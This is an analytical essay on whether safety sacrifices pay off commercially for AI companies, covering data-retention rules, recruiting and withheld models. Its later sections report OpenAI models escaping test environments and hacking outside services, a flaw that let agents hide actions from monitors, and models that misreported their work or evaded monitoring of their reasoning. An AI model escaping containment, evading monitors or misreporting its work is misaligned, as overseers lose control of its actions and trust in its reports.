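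Apart from safety, the main possible explanation for these sales is Claude's coding ability. If both of Menlo's figures measure spending, and coding made up half of the total, Anthropic's share of everything else would be only 26 per cent. A general reputation for safety should help at least as much in legal or medical work, where mistakes can do serious harm, as in programming. Anthropic's lead being concentrated in coding therefore suggests that businesses choose Claude mainly because it writes good code. The two explanations overlap, however, because training from human feedback may have helped make Claude a good programmer.

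InterCapital lists coding first among Claude's selling points and reliability for regulated industries second. It says Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made the company the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, because buyers there check governance before they sign. Such checks would allow a safety record to win sales. But the claim comes from an investment firm's description of the company, and a survey of what those buyers had rejected, and why, would be much stronger evidence.

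Anthropic gives investors another explanation of how it wins business customers. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the original prospectus, describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". But when Anthropic explains how Claude spreads through workplaces, it points to individual users. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, it says that people who experience Claude's value firsthand "become advocates within their organizations". An employee may like Claude without knowing anything about Anthropic's safety research.

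Businesses may also choose Claude for convenience, since those that already rent computing from Amazon or Google can add it without finding a new supplier. Anthropic made 48 per cent of its sales between January and September 2026 through cloud companies, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over the same period, so a few purchasing decisions can have a large effect on its sales, whatever most businesses think about safety.

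Sales in the third quarter of 2026 fit the view that customers care most about the product. Rijo's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters, but by only 47 per cent between the second and third. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog TheZvi, attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular versions of Claude and an impressive competing model from OpenAI. He also mentions Anthropic's rules on storing customers' data, and a claim that demand is seasonal. Anthropic had not abandoned its safety image that summer, so if he is right about the models, that image was not enough to keep revenue growing at its earlier rate. But fast-growing companies also tend to slow down as they get bigger, and one quarter's sales are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

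Businesses have shown little willingness to pay a high price for Anthropic's most advanced model. Fable 5, the version of that model on general sale, accounted for only about 11 per cent of business spending on Anthropic's products more than two months after its release. The payments company Ramp collected the spending data from 70,000 companies, and International Business Times reported the figure in *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. Analysts and investors mainly blamed Fable's price and the ability of cheaper models to do most everyday work. Many of those cheaper models were Anthropic's own, so the figure does not show whether businesses would pay more for Claude than for an equally capable model from a less careful company.

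### Safeguards that drive customers away

Some precautions make a product worse for the people who pay for it. Fable 5 redirected blocked queries in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester. That rate may be tolerable for most businesses, but the burden is heavier for a security company that tests its clients' defences, because it will ask exactly the kind of question that the safeguards exist to block.

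At Fable's launch, Anthropic also announced that the model would give less effective help to anyone building an advanced language model, without telling them. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

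Few customers stood to lose much directly, but hidden restrictions weaken the trust that makes a safety record valuable. A business that cannot inspect a model depends on its supplier to be honest about what the model does. The restriction also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Stratechery takes the restriction as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build such models. The restriction is no longer secret, but it still limits help to competitors, so Anthropic keeps the commercial benefit.

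Customers may also worry that a powerful model will suddenly become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July. The shutdown showed buyers the risk of depending on a model that officials consider dangerous, though it was not a sacrifice Anthropic chose. ITPro reports that 47 per cent of businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, based on a poll of 500 American executives that the automation company Zapier ran earlier in the year.

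### The data rule for Claude Fable

Anthropic's most costly safeguard for business customers was probably its rule on keeping their data. In June 2026 it announced that it would store all prompts to Fable and Mythos, and the models' replies, for 30 days. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing, and the new rule overrode them. Anthropic's terms let an organisation keep that protection for older Claude models, but only in workspaces without access to the new ones.

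The rule had a genuine safety purpose, because a hacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or security tools in another. A supplier that deletes each conversation immediately may miss the connection.

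Anthropic also expected to lose business because of the rule. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, by Metz, quotes a report in which the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Such a forecast is rare and useful evidence, but it is not conclusive, because a company can exaggerate an expected loss to look principled, and Anthropic did not estimate how much it would lose.

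According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because Anthropic's data retention requirement conflicted with privacy rules. These are largely the same regulated industries that InterCapital says prefer Anthropic for its safety. Microsoft also restricted its staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI said approved business customers could use its best models without any data storage.

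Stratechery's cynical explanation for the rule is that records of real use are extremely valuable for training better models. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data, but it had done nothing to guarantee this, such as leaving the data with a third party. Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would eventually start using the data unless it lost many customers over the rule.

Anthropic instead gave up its access to the data. In September it announced a replacement, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses must still keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, but they can use their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Software occasionally scans the records for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations. Anthropic developed the system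 with more than 100 customers and began introducing it on 23 November. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

The new system keeps the part of the rule that helps detect attacks and gives up the part that would have been useful for training. That counts somewhat against the cynical explanation but does not refute it, because Anthropic made the change only after customers had complained and OpenAI had offered them an alternative. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic's announcement came less than a month after OpenAI's. A commercial company that had failed to get the data might have done the same, although it could have matched OpenAI more simply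 by dropping the storage requirement.

Anthropic temporarily dropped the requirement for eligible businesses, letting them use Fable without stored records until the new system was ready for them. If those businesses were unlikely to launch attacks, the exception did little harm, but applying the original rule to them had also achieved little. If they did pose a risk, Anthropic accepted it for a few months to keep their business.

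The financial cost of the rule is hard to isolate because Fable was also expensive, and the government suspended it soon after its launch. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic responded to complaints about price, data storage and safeguards all at once, and estimated that the new version would cost 25 per cent less for typical work. If sales of Fable rise, the lower price may be as much the reason as the new data rule.

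## Recruiting and keeping staff

People often accept less money for work they believe in. Suppose a researcher would join a careful AI company for $900,000 a year but would want $1 million from an otherwise identical rival. The mission is then worth $100,000 a year to her, and the careful company can save that much on her salary. A mission may also win over scarce researchers whom several companies are bidding for. In principle, a safety sacrifice helps because it gives candidates better evidence of the mission than a careers page does.

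### Experiments on pay and recruitment

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested whether people ask for less pay when an employer seems socially responsible. In the first of two experiments, 434 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, stated the lowest payment they would take, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. The best-rated workers responded much more strongly: they normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but only about 1 cent more if they had read about the giving.

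In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Bids averaged $130.59 among people who saw no message and $73.10, or 44 per cent less, among those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment. A few very high bids explain part of the difference. When Burbano left out the highest and lowest 2 per cent of bids and allowed for how the bidders differed, the difference fell to about $33.

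The start-up had only stated its good intentions, so a commercial company can probably get some of this saving without making any sacrifice. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests why even selfish people may accept less pay. Those who asked for less tended to take the charitable giving as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. Workers who think this way might not mind if the company later dropped the good cause, provided it still paid them properly.

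Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job and how well they do it. They set up a real data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities, and sent one of four letters to each of the 1,103 people who asked for details. The letters offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and some included four extra sentences saying the firm served charitable clients at cost.

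| Hourly wage | Share who applied after the plain letter | Share who applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The extra sentences raised applications by about 24 per cent, three-quarters of the effect of paying $4 more an hour. The economists then hired 170 people for ten days. They estimated that those who had received the letter about charities spent about 15 per cent less time on each item and were slightly more accurate. They calculated that a firm spending $1 million a year on social responsibility would recover the money through better recruits if it employed at least 411 such workers, at a cost of about $2,400 per worker.

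A firm's charitable donations can also discourage workers. For *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (2018), Cassar and Meier worked with an Italian firm that paid about 3,000 online workers to write three advertising slogans and invited them to write three more. Compared with offering nothing extra, a cash bonus for writing the extra slogans raised the share of people who wrote more than three by 23 percentage points. A donation to charity on the same condition lowered it by 12 points, and a donation promised regardless lowered it by 8. Cassar and Meier argue that workers resent a donation that looks like a way of getting more work out of them, though some may have wanted the money themselves. Making the donation conditional mainly discouraged workers who did not care about charity.

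If they are right, the benefit to recruiting shrinks when staff suspect the company's motives, much as such suspicion hurts a company's reputation. List and Momeni (2021) found a different problem in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, an experiment with more than 1,500 workers. Introducing a social responsibility programme led 24 per cent more of them to shirk their main duties, perhaps because people who feel they are doing good allow themselves some bad behaviour. A related attitude may exist at Anthropic. According to a former employee quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, many staff believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit and therefore think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power".

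None of these workers was choosing between job offers worth fortunes, as an AI researcher might be. Their jobs lasted minutes or days, and the good cause often had little to do with the task. Anthropic's mission concerns the work itself, so it could matter more to staff, but the sums at stake are also large enough to outweigh it.

### Retention at AI companies

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, ranked Anthropic first among the main AI companies for keeping staff. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent stayed at least two years, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way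 round, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without making safety its main selling point, so the retention figures are weak evidence that Anthropic's mission keeps people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also points out that AI start-ups' small headcounts and short histories make their retention hard to assess. SignalFire expected some of the movement between companies because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the best at keeping engineers, and none of them recruits mainly on a promise of AI safety.

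According to newer figures from the data company Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3 (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Fast growth raises this ratio of hires to leavers even if staff are no more loyal. If 100 people leave a company of 1,000 and it ends the year with 2,000, it hired 1,100 people, or 11 for each leaver. If it loses the same 100 but grows only to 1,100, it hired 2 for each leaver. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number just months earlier, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026).

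Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign came closer to directly testing what staff valued. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to leading researchers at several rivals. According to the news site OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and added that his employees were staying anyway. Meta evidently thought values mattered to these researchers. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* says Meta assured them that it would move away from releasing models for anyone to use and alter, a practice Anthropic's staff considered dangerous.

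But an Anthropic researcher who turned Meta down may also have been making a good investment. Shares worth $100,000 in 2023 would have been worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, but staff who saw the company's sales growing had reason to hope for it. Meta's problems also drove people away. Exame reports that several of its expensive recruits left soon after arriving, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* blames layoffs and forced reassignments for a wave of resignations among its engineers. To tell whether researchers stayed at Anthropic for the mission or the money, outsiders would need to know which offers they refused and what they expected their shares to be worth.

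### How many researchers would repay a lost contract

Northgate, the invented company that gave up $100 million in profit by refusing a contract, expected to save $20 million in recruiting. Suppose each researcher who leaves costs it $4 million in recruiters' fees, signing bonuses and delayed work. Northgate would save the $20 million if five researchers who would otherwise have left stayed because of the refusal, and it would need 25 such researchers to cover the whole loss.

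Whether 25 is realistic depends on how many researchers Northgate has. If it has 200 and normally loses 15 per cent a year, 30 would leave, and the refusal would have to keep 25 of them. If it has 2,000, 300 would leave, and the departure rate would only have to fall from 15 to 13.75 per cent. The same refusal could therefore pay for itself at a large company and still be a net sacrifice at a small one.

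Lower pay could repay the cost even faster. If the refusal led 2,000 researchers to accept $50,000 a year less than they would otherwise have demanded, Northgate would recover the $100 million in one year. Outsiders would struggle to detect this saving, because it would consist of pay rises the company never had to give. Anthropic's salaries are not low in absolute terms. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* puts base pay for Anthropic's "staff" software engineers, a senior grade, at $350,000 to $850,000.

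A refusal can also attract new applicants, as the support that rival companies' employees gave Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

### Staff as a check on the company

Customers who reward a refusal this month may not notice a broken promise next year. Employees see more of the company's decisions, and they can resign or speak out. A company that fills its research teams with people who care about safety therefore makes its promises harder to break. If 300 of Northgate's researchers would leave over a broken promise, and each departure cost $4 million, breaking it would cost the company $1.2 billion, whatever its managers' motives.

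OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and within two weeks created a board committee on safety and security that included Sam Altman. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure strengthened a competitor.

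Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let people keep their shares. The departing staff had won more freedom to speak, but it is much less clear that they had changed how OpenAI built its models.

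Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen, inside the company and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no particular decision, so outsiders could not check his complaint, and Anthropic had nothing specific to reverse.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September had more visible consequences. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. On the day of the stock market listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters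 who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, Nolan reports. Anthropic had offered more outside scrutiny but had not given up the work he opposed. Eleven days after the protest, it delayed its next model, though Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

Employees who resign may lose a fortune in shares, which can make a resignation strong evidence of what they believe. Ivan Vendrov left Anthropic in 2023, before any of his shares vested, because he doubted that commercial projects such as automating customer support served the mission. But in an essay quoted in NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, he admits that he had not thought about the shares at all, so losing them is weak evidence of how strong his convictions were.

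Employees who stay may find it hard to disagree with their leaders. In NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a columnist reports former employees saying it was difficult to contradict the company's view on existential risk when talking to colleagues. Staff who accept that view may not object when their leaders say the mission requires building faster.

### A larger and richer workforce

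Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Vendrov recalls a co-founder objecting to free sushi at the office, saying that staff were not there to get rich and that he would prefer rice and beans.

By November 2026 nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were millionaires, according to The Week. The workforce had more than doubled since the end of 2025, so most employees had joined within the past year. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Amodei himself has worried that new recruits are coming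 for the money, Exame reports.

Anthropic tries to find out why candidates want to join. According to Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, one applicant said that an interviewer described a scenario in which safety concerns crashed the company's stock. Another wrote that he admitted he would be unhappy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike his answer. Two former employees dispute that interviewers ask this question. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Once applicants know which answer the company wants, people who care only about money can give it as easily as people who believe in the mission.

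The listing could make it easier for staff to object. Employees who can sell their shares, once the restrictions on selling end, may no longer need their salaries, so they can resign more easily. But threatening to leave works only if the company would struggle to replace them. Some researchers fear that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over part of the work of building new models, according to Exame. If that happens, companies will also find it easier to ignore employees who object on safety grounds.

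## Delayed and withheld models

A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales when they are most profitable. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, explained in June 2026 that developers earn back a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was criticising government limits on who could use new models, but a voluntary delay loses the same sales.

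Suppose the invented company Northgate has a new model that will bring in $100 million a week in extra profit until rivals match it, and $20 million a week afterwards. Rivals will match it 20 weeks from now, and Northgate will replace it 50 weeks from now. Releasing it immediately would earn $2.6 billion, from 20 weeks at $100 million and 30 at $20 million. If Northgate waits six weeks and its rivals don't, it loses six of the $100 million weeks, or $600 million. If the rivals' models also arrive six weeks late, Northgate still leads for 20 weeks and loses six of the $20 million weeks, or $120 million. Delay costs much less when rivals slow down too, so a company that wants to wait has a financial reason to ask for an industry-wide slowdown.

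### What a company gets back by waiting

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Journalists may repeat the claim for free, and the publicity is worth most if the company soon sells a safer version. But the warning can frighten customers or lead officials to restrict the model, so the company can't count on a gain.

Northgate may not have earned the full $100 million a week. If it has enough computing capacity to meet only a quarter of the demand during those six weeks, an immediate release would bring in $25 million a week, so the delay costs $150 million instead of $600 million. Northgate could also sell the model to a few approved customers, who may pay a high price because nobody else has it. If they pay a total of $40 million a week and Northgate has just enough capacity to serve them, it earns more from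 the restricted release than the $25 million a week it would get from a general one.

Waiting can also prevent lawsuits. If an immediate release carried a 2 per cent chance of an attack for which Northgate would have to pay $10 billion, and six weeks of safety work removed that risk, the delay would save $200 million on average.

Competitors can collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, which developers call distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Withholding a model from the public makes copying harder. Each week that withholding added to Northgate's lead would be worth $80 million, the difference in value between a week in the lead and an ordinary week.

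The model may also be a disappointment. A company gives up little by withholding a model few people would have bought, and safety is a more flattering explanation than poor quality. Its staff can still use the model, for instance to write code for the next one, unless the company also stops internal use.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types. It published only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model, saying people could use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

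The delay cost OpenAI little money, because it did not sell access to language models until 2020. In 2019 it mainly gave up goodwill among researchers, many of whom expected it to publish its work and accused it of seeking publicity. It did get publicity, including headlines about a model too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but it had many possible reasons besides the publicity.

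OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access to study misuse. A company interested only in headlines would have had less reason to do this. But two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size that August, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology scarce for long. With so little money at stake, either mild concern about misuse or a mild wish for attention could explain the delay. Records of what OpenAI's leaders discussed before the announcement would be better evidence of their motives than anything they gave up.

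### The first Claude

Anthropic's delay of the first Claude probably cost much more. The company had a working version in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and held it back for roughly six months. CSET praised the decision and thought Anthropic could not recover what the delay cost. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke.

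Claude was probably good enough to attract users, since ChatGPT attracted millions with similar abilities. The delay may have cost Anthropic more than any other sacrifice Amodei says it has made for its mission, because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot while Anthropic came to depend on business customers. But in mid-2022 nobody had seen a chatbot become a mass-market product, so Anthropic may have expected to lose far less than it did. That would make the delay a smaller net sacrifice.

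Critics object that OpenAI staff already knew what Claude could do. One suggested that a demonstration of Claude had helped prompt OpenAI to build ChatGPT, though he put the chance of this at only about 30 per cent. If he is right, keeping Claude off the market did less to prevent a race than CSET's account implies. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives unless its leaders knew, when they decided to wait, that OpenAI staff had learned what Claude could do. Private demonstrations could also have impressed investors and recruits, giving Anthropic some of the benefits of a launch without the sales.

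A commercial company might have waited too. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it widely, partly because mistakes could have damaged the company's reputation. This reason would have been weaker for Anthropic, which had no search engine or advertising business to protect. But a young company hoping to sell to cautious businesses had reason to avoid an embarrassing first product.

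Some people who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would release only models weaker than the best available. Anthropic later released leading models, and some of its employees have said that it never explicitly committed to such a policy. The delay was therefore a poor predictor of the company's later releases, whatever its leaders intended at the time. Anthropic's 2022 sales forecasts would show how much it expected to lose, and a list of the safety tests it ran while Claude was on hold would show whether it used the time for safety work.

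### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

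Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The model was therefore ready to sell, at least to some customers, and Anthropic planned to do so. The free use also cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure is what customers would have paid. If computing costs were 40 per cent of the price, the free use cost Anthropic at most $40 million.

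The danger was probably real. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, whose maintainers have since fixed it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the model also alarmed outside security experts. Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft blog post warning that such models would far outpace defenders, but it wrote the draft for publication, so the leak is not evidence of what its leaders thought privately.

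Sceptics already distrusted Anthropic's warnings. In February it had weakened a promise to pause training models it could not control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Withholding Mythos two months later suited that marketing. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release to the public. The report could help outsiders study the danger and show potential customers how powerful Anthropic's models had become.

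Anthropic would also have had commercial reasons to restrict Mythos. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and attackers could have used Mythos to attack those companies' software. Anthropic could also have faced lawsuits. But *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the restricted launch a departure from earlier releases of leading commercial models, so Anthropic was not following an industry custom.

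Most customers waited only two months for a model of this class. In June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview. According to the news site ForkLog, subscribers could use Fable at no extra charge until 22 June, after which they would need to buy credits unless Anthropic extended the offer. A company short of computing capacity might impose such a limit, but so might one with plenty of capacity if its model were expensive.

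Anthropic also widened access to the less restricted version, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68 per cent below those for Mythos Preview. In one test of finding known flaws, Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, slightly above Mythos 5.1's 78.3 per cent. Anthropic now sells the public a model with comparable hacking ability, but its safeguards block most use of that ability.

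Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could sell models like Mythos widely. Its internal records could show whether Fable went on sale when the safeguards were ready or when the company had enough computing capacity. If Anthropic had the capacity in April and expected a general release to earn much more than the restricted one, the two-month wait would be fairly strong evidence of sincerity. If it could not have served more customers anyway, the wait would be very weak evidence of it.

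### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra, a separate model it was developing, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. It described its response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). A second escape in September led to another pause.

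| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security standards | OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run restarted |
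| Late September to 1 October | Training and tool-using work with its most capable models | Work resumed without internet access |

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost directly to customers. The revenue OpenAI lost by delaying Astra is harder to estimate because the planned release date was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI's first public warning about it.

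A commercial company would also have stopped some work after its models attacked outside businesses, because it would have feared lawsuits and lost customers and wanted to fix its own security. The repairs were evidently necessary. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI told AI agents to try to escape its research environments, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

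The breadth of the September pause is better evidence of concern for safety. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline had reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped similar work with all its most capable models, though it could have fixed that run and continued the others. Still, the pause lasted only 11 days, and a third escape would have been very embarrassing. Self-interest alone would be a less convincing explanation for the pause if other companies that had similar incidents kept training while they made repairs.

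When Astra went on sale, OpenAI restricted its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Other customers got a model with safeguards that could sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These limits were a real sacrifice, but the safety work also gave OpenAI something to advertise. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's most "aligned", meaning the one most likely to do what people intend. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an older model without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI told customers they could therefore delegate work to Astra with more confidence.

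### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users truthfully what it had done and at staying within its instructions. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Reporter.gr), which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

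OpenAI therefore seems to have given up a product that was close to launch. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have received a lot of attention. But the faults were also commercial, since businesses do not want software that reports work as finished when it isn't, or that uses outside services without permission. A company with no interest in safety might have withheld the model to avoid angering customers.

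OpenAI also had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra was already available and that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. The gross cost of shelving GPT-6.1 was therefore only the profit it would have added to theirs. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

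The replacement, GPT-6.2, has a fault similar to one OpenAI gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1. According to the OpenAI safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard the second time. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing both models' results on the same tests. Its trial customers' opinions would help clarify its motive. If they preferred GPT-6.1 to GPT-6 despite its faults, OpenAI probably gave up sales by shelving it, but if they disliked it, the company was mostly avoiding a bad product.

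## Standing with governments and burdens on rivals

A delay hurts a company less when its competitors have to wait too, and often only a government can make them wait. Governments also award contracts, license exports and grant visas to foreign staff, so AI companies have good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials. A safety sacrifice may earn a company some goodwill and make officials more willing to take its advice on rules that would also bind its rivals.

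### How companies gain from rules

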